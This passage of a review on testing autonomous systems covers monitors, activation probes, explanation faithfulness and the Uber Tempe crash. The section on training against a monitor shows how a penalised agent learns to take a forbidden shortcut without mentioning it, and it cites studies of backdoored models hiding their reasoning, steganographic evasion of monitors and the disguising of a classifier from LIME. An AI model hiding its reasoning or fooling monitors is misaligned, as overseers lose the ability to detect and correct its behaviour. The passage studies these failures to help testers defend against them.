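|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, about 4.5 per cent. If the system makes one decision a second, staff get roughly 72 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without missing any more hazards.

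Tatsat and Shater's results show the same effect. On the NVIDIA data, about 7 per cent of GPT-OSS's tool calls were high risk, and 49 of the probe's 69 high-risk alerts were correct. The probe caught 71 per cent of high-risk calls and gave a false alarm on 2.2 per cent of the others. If one call in 1,000 were high risk and those two rates stayed the same, about 3 per cent of the probe's alerts would be correct.

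Testing is a better setting for such a monitor than routine service, because testers choose difficult scenarios. If one decision in 20 is hazardous, about 71 per cent of alerts from the probe with 95 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms would be correct. As developers fix the system's faults, hazardous decisions become rarer and a larger share of alerts are false, so the same monitor can perform well early in a test campaign and become a nuisance later.

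Engineers can also follow each alert with a second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69 per cent of the alerts that passed both would be real, though together they would miss nearly 10 per cent of hazards instead of 5. Two probes on the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a check on something else, such as the aircraft's distance from a boundary, would help more. SAFE's limit on false alarms applies to a whole run, whereas a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per decision can mean several false alarms in every run.

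### Turning activations into words

A forecast doesn't show staff what to look for, and someone has to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have therefore begun training language models to describe activations in plain language.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. An engineer extracts the activations and asks, for instance, what information they contain about the model's user. To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answer, usually because it was in the text the other model was processing. That leaves some doubt about the oracle's answers to other kinds of questions.

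Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic avoid the need for known answers by training two models together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. The researchers train both models to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. They report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no better than an average one and 1 if it is perfect. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

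The training doesn't reward truth directly, and the texts often contain invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the text might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts usually got the general theme right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points in the passage. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the rate of false claims did not fall as training continued.

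Extra training can also make a reader worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that readers trained further on the activations of a model with a hidden word can develop blind spots for particular concepts. This is a serious problem for a monitor because a tester would see an ordinary description that omitted the important part and have no reason to doubt it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that produces only single words. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in an activation at one layer would alter the model's final layer, now and later in the text, and averages this over 1,000 passages. The result is one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J, and then applying the model's own last step for choosing words, gives a score for every word or word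 fragment in its vocabulary:

> scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if it doesn't produce them this time. When the researchers asked a model to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the list, although neither was in the question or the answer.

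Once the researchers have computed the matrices, a reading takes little calculation, so the lens could plausibly run during a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method needs a model as large as the one under test to generate a whole paragraph for every activation that staff want to read. But the lens gives poor results in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and it misses concepts that don't fit in a single word fragment. It also requires the model to have a vocabulary. A network that only points a satellite has none, so its testers would have to rely on probes and labelled features.

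Current methods can indicate that a system will probably fail, but each team has to measure the error rates on its own system. They can also show which features are active, provided that staff treat the feature labels as approximate. No method yet reliably shows why the system acts. The sentence or list of words a method produces may describe something the network represents but doesn't use in its decision, and staff need a separate experiment to establish that the network uses it.

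Anthropic's engineers used readings of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity to trace a fault to its cause while checking the model before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts generated from its activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The team therefore searched the training data and found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

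## Does the explanation give the real cause of the action?

Anthropic's engineers formed a suspicion about the Russian answers after reading text generated from Claude's activations, and the training data supported it. Test staff may have to act on an explanation without such evidence. They therefore need to know how often explanations are right, because how convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

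An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually caused the decision. If the system turns left because it misread a radar return, but the screen shows an obstacle as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful. It can still be plausible, because there may well be an obstacle and avoiding it is sensible.

### Changing the supposed cause

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause while holding everything else fixed, then checking whether the action changes. If the aircraft still turns left after they delete the obstacle from its world model, the turn on that flight did not depend on the obstacle.

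A network's output often shifts slightly after any change to its input, even a meaningless one. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, allow for this when they edit a driving model's written reason. They subtract the effect of a harmless rewording:

> effect = D(path with changed reason, original path) − D(path with reworded reason, original path)

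D is the distance between two planned paths. Suppose the original reason is "stop for the pedestrian". The version with a changed meaning might be "the path is clear", and the reworded version might be "halt because someone is crossing". If both versions move the planned path by 0.3 metres, the meaning of the text had no measurable effect.

An edit can also change more than intended. Deleting a parked truck from a scene opens up the lane it was blocking, and the car may respond to the free lane rather than to the truck's absence. Researchers call this a *fat-hand* intervention. Even when an edit changes only the intended factor, the result shows only that the factor made some difference, so an explanation can pass the test and still omit something that mattered more.

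Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves performance. NVIDIA's finding that its model drove better when it wrote reasons is evidence that the reasons were functional. Writing them might improve the car's driving in general without giving the cause of any particular turn.

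### Attribution maps

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

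When the researchers randomised parts of the network, maps made by plain differentiation changed a great deal, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of the picture using one of the network's late layers. But guided backpropagation, a variant of differentiation that discards negative values as it works backward, produced almost the same map however much of the network they randomised. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network.

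After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled. The method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the network does. An engineer who judged the map by eye could easily mistake it for a genuine explanation.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a map is right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the randomisation check as a necessary condition. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how researchers draw the random weights. Yona and Greenfeld showed that it also depends on the data, which according to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) means that nobody should compare methods on this check alone.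 Researchers still use the check; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and the maps changed considerably when the weights were randomised.

A developer who wants to hide something can defeat some of these methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked LIME and a related method, SHAP, which weights its altered inputs by a rule from game theory. Both methods query the classifier with altered inputs that rarely resemble real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and built a classifier, e, with two modes:

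> e(x) = f(x), if x looks like real data
>
> e(x) = ψ(x), otherwise

Here f is the classifier the developer wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one for the explanation method to find. In one experiment, f labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race, and ψ used a meaningless feature that the researchers had added. LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the disguised classifier still decided every real case by race. The attack worked less well against SHAP. With one such feature, it removed race from first place in 84 per cent of cases, and the disguised classifier agreed with the original on 91 per cent of cases. Work on defences continued with *SHLIME* (2025).

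Few manufacturers will try to deceive their testers in this way, but the weakness the attack exploits exists even when nobody intends to deceive. A classifier trained without images containing grey squares may respond to one unpredictably. If its "truck" score falls when a grey patch covers the trees behind a launcher, the cause may be the patch itself rather than the loss of the trees. A photograph of the launcher on open ground would be better evidence of whether the trees affect the score.

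Atrey and colleagues studied agents that act over time, which is closer to a tester's problem. They trained agents to play Atari games, then changed the state of the game instead of editing the pixels directly. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The saliency maps highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which seemed to support a popular explanation that such agents learn to aim the ball through gaps. When they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored them, the highlighted area did not reliably follow the gap.

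In another game, Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000 or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, by different amounts depending on the change, while the maps stayed much the same. The score evidently affected the agent's play, but the maps could not show how. Enemies were also bright at times. Their brightness had almost nothing to do with their distance from the player, though an observer would guess otherwise.

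Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had supported with such maps. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment. They recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. Their agents were small and the games simple, but a larger network gives no more reason to trust an untested map.

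### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that when a lot depends on the decision, designers should use models whose workings people can follow instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original, so any useful explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones those are. When something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot two models.

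A model that accurately imitates another may still rely on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the predictions of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the attention map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

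Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data.

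One objection is that her argument about imitation applies to LIME, which fits a surrogate model, but not to every explanation. A replay runs the original software, so the statement "without the launcher, the aircraft flies straight on" can be exactly true. It leaves out nearly everything else about the program, but that is a less serious fault than being wrong.

Rudin's best examples also use tables of variables that already mean something, such as age, whereas a single camera pixel means nothing by itself. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. Porter and colleagues expected readable systems to perform worse than neural networks. Neither view settles which kind of model would perform better on a particular aircraft, so a programme that can afford it should train both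 and compare them on the same scenarios.

Testers seldom choose the design, so her advice comes too late for a finished system. It is more useful to a buyer drafting the next contract, and it adds to the case for hybrid systems that pass readable results between modules.

### Stated reasons in language models

Researchers can check a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, by planting a cause and seeing whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. There were six kinds, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and information about how a grader would mark the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they knew it was a cause, and they looked for it in the text:

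> acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose text admits the hint's influence ÷ all answers the hint changed

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail is not evidence that an account is faithful.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, which suggests that the low figures for the first two models don't apply to all models. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. When the hint was a user's suggestion, models mentioned its influence only about 54 per cent of the time, and agents will often meet this kind of pressure in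 use.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A keyword shows only that the text mentions the hint, so the first figure may be too high. Still, a tester who reads only an agent's closing summary will miss many of the acknowledgements. The percentages also depend on how the texts are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

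Omissions also occur when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one of the arguments can't be what determined the answer.

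### Stated reasons in driving and robot models

For a vehicle, the question is whether the written reason affects the path. Manalu and colleagues let four driving models write their reasons, edited the text, and had each model plan again from the same camera images. In one edit they deleted the text. In another they rewrote its decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. In a third they inserted a decision from a different scene. They also blanked out the cameras to provide a scale. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording:

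| | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the absence of text than to its meaning. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision altered its path no more than rewording it did. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but Manalu and colleagues still call its text weakly coupled to its driving because the text's largest effect was only a fifth of the effect of losing the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has very little information to drive by. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres further than rewording it did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

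Another set of experiments, VLADriveBench, produced a similar ranking. According to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5's text causally shapes its actions, but ORION's text does not.

A small effect isn't necessarily a defect in the driving. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is plainly in view, a good driver should ignore the text. The strictest definition of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues consider requires that the images affect the car's path only through the text. A car that met this definition would act on a wrong sentence even when its cameras contradicted it. Designers may reasonably prefer a car that ignores the wrong sentence, but then the text can't fully explain why the car acts.

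Checking that the car does what its text describes is not enough to show that the text caused the action. When AutoVLA's text committed the car to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, yet changing the decision in the text had a fairly small effect on the path. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instruction.

The Alpamayo models had the opposite problem. Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence its path, but the model went in the direction it had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly fewer than a coin toss would give. Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended. A car that nudges left within a lane that bends right can end up on the right.

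Yu and colleagues took the lane into account and found better agreement. Human annotators examined 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. They rejected 50 reasons, 43 because they relied on something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 sound reasons, 74 matched the path, so about half of the 150 were both sound and consistent with what the car planned to do. Reasons were most often sound for routine driving such as keeping in lane (61 of 75) and least often for harder manoeuvres such as changing lane (16 of 42).

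Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't predict how often the model is wrong on an ordinary trip. One annotator labelled most of the reasons. But the mismatches still seem worth a tester's attention, because 27 per cent of the paths that contradicted a sound reason were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of those that matched. A contradiction can be a sign that something is wrong even when nobody knows whether the fault is in the text or the path.

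Researchers sometimes change the scene and observe how the model's written reason and path respond. Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path moved 5.3 times as far when its written reason also changed. A larger disturbance in the images could have changed both, so this doesn't show that the reason moved the path. Manalu and colleagues removed from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text consistently dropped the object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, the stated manoeuvre switched from a nudge right to a nudge left, but the path hardly moved.

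*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared whole models by asking 13 of them which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning a path for the changed scene. Comparing so few models gives only weak evidence about any one of them, but the result is a reason for testers not to treat good answers as proof of sound driving.

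There is less evidence on robot arms, and it points the same way. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts a robot's reasoning short after each step and measures how much the resulting action differs from the action after full reasoning. With no reasoning, the difference was notably small, probably because developers had adapted the robot's model from one that never wrote any. *ARC* (2026) examines attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of a calculation. The part of the robot's network that produces movements gave most of its weight to the images and little to the text. After training on texts that link each action to its intended effect, it gave the text much more weight. *ARC* treats attention as a clue to the cause, not proof of it.

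A weak link between explanation and action can come from the model's design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some driving models compute the text and the path separately from the same visual features, because waiting for the text would make the car react too slowly. In such a model, the text can't cause the path. Designers can instead force the vehicle to follow its stated decision, though *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that such guarantees have mostly come from rule-based programs outside the planner.

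### Training against a monitor

If a monitor finds unfaithful or alarming text, a developer may be tempted to train the system until the alarms stop. This can remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by cutting through a restricted area. Its training gives 10 points for the shortcut and 8 for the permitted route, and takes off 5 whenever a monitor finds the shortcut in the robot's reasoning text. The numbers are invented:

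| | Task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Takes the permitted route | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes nothing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Before the penalty was introduced, the robot gained nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its text. With the penalty, it earns the highest total by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Neither the training program nor the robot needs a concept of deception for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever earns more and the penalty depends only on the words. The permitted route would earn more if the monitor could detect the shortcut in the robot's movements, or if the robot had to work out the shortcut in writing before taking it.

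Experiments support several parts of this reasoning. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward, the models exploited it more but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. The training did not penalise mentions, so a model's text can fail to match its behaviour even without a monitor. Severi and colleagues found that models with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) can act on it while writing reasoning that looks harmless. Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can encode their reasoning in text that reads as something else, so even a model that needs to write down its steps might hide them from a monitor.

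Training can easily improve a driving model's path without improving the reasons it writes for that path. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where an annotator judged that the written reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

Training can also strengthen the link between explanation and action. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not gone through reinforcement learning and the later Alpamayo-1.5, which had. All three edits that changed the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo-1.5 more. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that rewards text for being consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action. A better score from that critic would be weak evidence of a stronger link, because a model can write consistent text and compute its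 path some other way. They therefore also edited scenes to include rare hazards, and the trained model responded to these changes 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model.

The same problem affects a probe on activations. If developers reward a network for keeping a probe's hazard score low, the network may learn to represent the hazard in a form the probe can't detect. The problem can also arise without training on the score, if developers build twenty versions of a system and submit the one with the fewest alarms. Test teams would therefore benefit from keeping at least one monitor that the developer has never trained or selected against, and from repeating the causal experiments after every round of training.

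### Activations and interventions

A probe can read a property accurately from a network's activations even if the network never uses that property. A drone's camera network may represent dusk simply because light affects every picture. If engineers find that their hazard probe actually detects dusk, they can't conclude that the drone fails *because* its network detects dusk.

To find out, they have to change the activations and let the network finish its calculation. Suppose a sparse autoencoder, the network that splits activations into labelled features, finds a feature for trees with value zᵢ. The engineers can remove it like this:

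> h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Here h is the original list of activations, and dᵢ is the list of numbers that the autoencoder adds for each unit of feature i when it rebuilds h. The subtraction removes the trees' contribution to h and leaves the rest unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The rest of the network then runs on h′.

Suppose the drone's network gives a left turn a probability of 0.90, and removing the tree feature lowers this to 0.35. The engineers should also remove several unrelated features of similar size. If those removals leave the probability near 0.90, the tree feature was a cause of the turn. If removing the tree feature had also left the probability near 0.90, the feature probably just accompanied the turn, although another part of the network may have taken over its role. If every removal lowers the probability, the removals are damaging the network generally,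 and the result is not evidence about the tree feature.

Many studies do not establish whether the explanation gives the real cause of the action. Tatsat and Shater removed features only from their probe's input, and removing random features barely changed the probe's answers. They say that finding out what controls the agent's tool calls would require changing the features while the agent generates its action.

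Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a feature's label is correct. If the "tree" feature also responds to tall fences, removing it shows that the feature caused the turn, but the engineers still have to find out what the feature was responding to.

### What a log can't explain

A log can contain the exact value the software used, such as the label "truck" that a route planner read from the world model. Replaying the decision with "launcher" in place of "truck" will show whether the label caused the route.

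That establishes what caused the route but not what caused the label. Even with an exact record of every activation in the classifier, an engineer would not know whether the trees or the launcher's outline caused the wrong label. To find out, the engineer has to intervene again, one stage earlier, by removing the trees from the image and rerunning the classifier. Manalu and colleagues used an editing program that also removes an object's shadows and reflections, because a network can still respond to those after the object is gone.

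Logs of outward behaviour provide even less information about why a system acted. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) trains a driving model on reasons that other AI models infer from recorded drives. It warns that the recorded motion doesn't determine the driver's intent, because the same movement can have different causes. For example, a driver who slows before a junction may be giving way to a cyclist or preparing to turn.

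### What testers can use each explanation for

If later stages demonstrably use the logged values, the log is good evidence of which stage failed, and a test team can use it to decide whether to send a fault to the perception or planning engineers. The team should first replay at least a few decisions with altered values to confirm that the planner doesn't also receive the raw image.

A replay of the original software supports a definite claim about one decision, such as that this aircraft would not have turned without this launcher, but it doesn't show that launchers cause every such turn. It is the only kind of explanation here that includes a test of cause, and engineers can normally rely on it when they choose what to repair.

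An attribution map can look sensible even when the network's weights are random. A map is therefore enough to justify an afternoon of further experiments on the ground, but not a change to the software, and still less a decision to clear the system of a suspected fault.

Stated reasons are useful when they are alarming or contradict the action. A tester who reads that a car plans to overtake into oncoming traffic should stop the run without first checking whether the text controls the car's path. Reassuring text deserves much less weight, because stated reasons often omit what influenced the model. The exception is a design in which the text is the only instruction the next component receives.

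Activation readings can justify a warning once the team has measured their error rates on its own system. Engineers should treat a named feature as the cause of an action only after altering it in the running network and seeing the action change.

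## Does a live explanation help test staff act in time?

A safety driver or range safety officer may have only a few seconds to stop a test. Even a correct explanation is useless if it takes longer than that to produce, read and act on. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good case to examine because the car recorded what its software computed and a camera recorded where the driver was looking.

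Before the investigation finished, Sparrow and colleagues had suggested the four possible causes described earlier: a wrong label, a wrong position, a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, or a decision to leave the response to the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019, and they contain elements of three of these causes.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

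The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. This is how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
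| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its changes of label made its predictions of her path worse. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to follow the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

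The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to travel along the next lane. Uber had not programmed the car to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Even so, the software might have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she was fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. Avoiding her would have required braking harder than the limit Uber had set for the software, 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). In such an emergency, the car suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent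 manoeuvres.

The car gave no alert when the delay began. It sounded one only 0.2 seconds before the impact, as it planned to slow down gently. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The wrong labels were a fault of perception, the wrong paths were a fault of reasoning, and the decision to rely on the driver in an emergency was a design choice. The only suggestion the timeline doesn't support is that the car misjudged the pedestrian's position, since it tracked her until the impact. An engineer who stopped looking after finding one of the three causes would have left the other two in place.

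### What a display could have changed

A tablet on the centre console showed the driver the route and the car's movement, and let her record unusual events with one or two taps. For the last 19 minutes of the trip, it displayed nothing that required a response. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

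An attentive driver would not have needed a live explanation to act in time. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the driver's view of the pedestrian and that the street lighting was good enough to see her. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

If the tablet had also displayed the car's world model, it would have shown an object outside the car's path for the first four seconds after the radar detected her. This would have faithfully explained why the car kept going, but a driver who trusted it might have been slower to brake. The driver would have had to look at the road to learn that the world model was wrong.

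The changing labels would have been a better warning. An alarm triggered by an object's third change of label would have gone off about 3.8 seconds before the impact, possibly early enough for a distracted driver to look up and brake. It would have had to be audible, because the driver was not looking at the tablet. Whether such an alarm is practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects change. If it goes off at every junction, drivers will soon learn to ignore it.

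The Volvo already had a simpler warning system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two companies expected the Volvo and Uber radars to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. Still, neither the warning nor the braking required anyone to understand Uber's software.

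The tablet also indirectly made the test less safe. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. When the tablet made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and removed a colleague who might have noticed the hazard or her inattention.

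Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB links her distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. People are therefore more likely to miss the failures of a more reliable system. Test staff may well become complacent in the same way about a screen of explanations that are nearly always routine.

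When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and left Volvo's warning and braking systems on. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and a supervisor received a report. A team that wants someone to read a live explanation would do well to give that job to a second person.

### The time budget

For staff to prevent harm, five steps must fit into the time before the hazard:

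> detection + display + human reaction + command link + manoeuvre < time to hazard

*Detection* is the time the monitor needs to identify a problem. *Display* covers sending the information to the screen and drawing it. *Human reaction* includes noticing the message, understanding it, deciding and pressing the button. The *command link* carries the order back to the system, and the *manoeuvre* is the stop or turn that avoids the hazard. The time to the hazard runs from the first sign of trouble until the system would reach the hazard if nobody acted.

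The manoeuvre term is shorter than the braking time because the car slows as it brakes. In the Tempe tests, full braking from about 71 km/h took 2.1 seconds but covered only about 21 metres, which the car would travel in 1.1 seconds without braking. The driver therefore has to start braking at least 1.1 seconds before the impact, plus a little for the brakes to take hold. The NTSB used a more cautious deadline of about two seconds.

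**Illustrative case.** The small aircraft from the earlier example is flying at 20 metres per second towards a fence 240 metres away. It will reach the fence in 12 seconds. The software has misread a coordinate and placed its goal on the other side. As before, it needs 71 metres to turn, or about 3.5 seconds of flight at that speed. The other times in this table are invented:

| Seconds | Alarm only | Alarm with a one-line reason | Full explanation |
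|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Display | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human reaction | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Command link | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manoeuvre | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Time to spare | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The safety officer has time to read "Goal is outside the fence" but not a full account of how the aircraft chose its route. In the last column, the aircraft would go about 50 metres past the fence before the turn took effect. At twice the speed, the turn alone would take about 280 metres, so even an instant reaction from the same starting distance would not keep the aircraft inside the fence.

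If the monitor could read the planned route before the aircraft turned towards the fence, the warning would come five seconds earlier than in the table. The safety officer would then have 17 seconds, and even the full explanation would leave 2.5 seconds to spare. Access to the system's internal state helps staff act in time if it brings the warning forward by more than it adds to the reading time. Among the activation monitors described earlier, BetterNet gave nearly six minutes' warning, while SAFE's alarms often came after the robot had made its mistake.

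Some explanations will always take too long. A map that takes half a minute to compute won't appear until after the 12 seconds have passed. Sparrow and colleagues also warned that some machine decisions may be too fast, or happen too far away, for people to oversee adequately. Automatic takeover avoids the problem because it doesn't have to wait for the display, the human or the command link.

Staff can also gain time by making the system wait. A software agent may call a tool within milliseconds of choosing it, but testers can hold the call until someone approves it. The approver can then read a long explanation before the agent acts, but the test goes much more slowly and the approver may start to approve calls out of habit. A car in traffic usually can't wait, and an aircraft can wait only if it has somewhere safe to circle.

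### What experiments on people have found

The time people need depends on what the screen shows them. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model with three levels of transparency. At the first level, the operator sees the agent's goals and proposed actions. The second level adds the agent's reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

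*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels in a simulation. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles using a software agent that recommended plans. The agent did not always recommend the best plan, so participants had to decide when to reject its recommendation. They made better decisions as the display added reasoning and then uncertainty. Their trust in the agent also rose, but their workload and response time did not.

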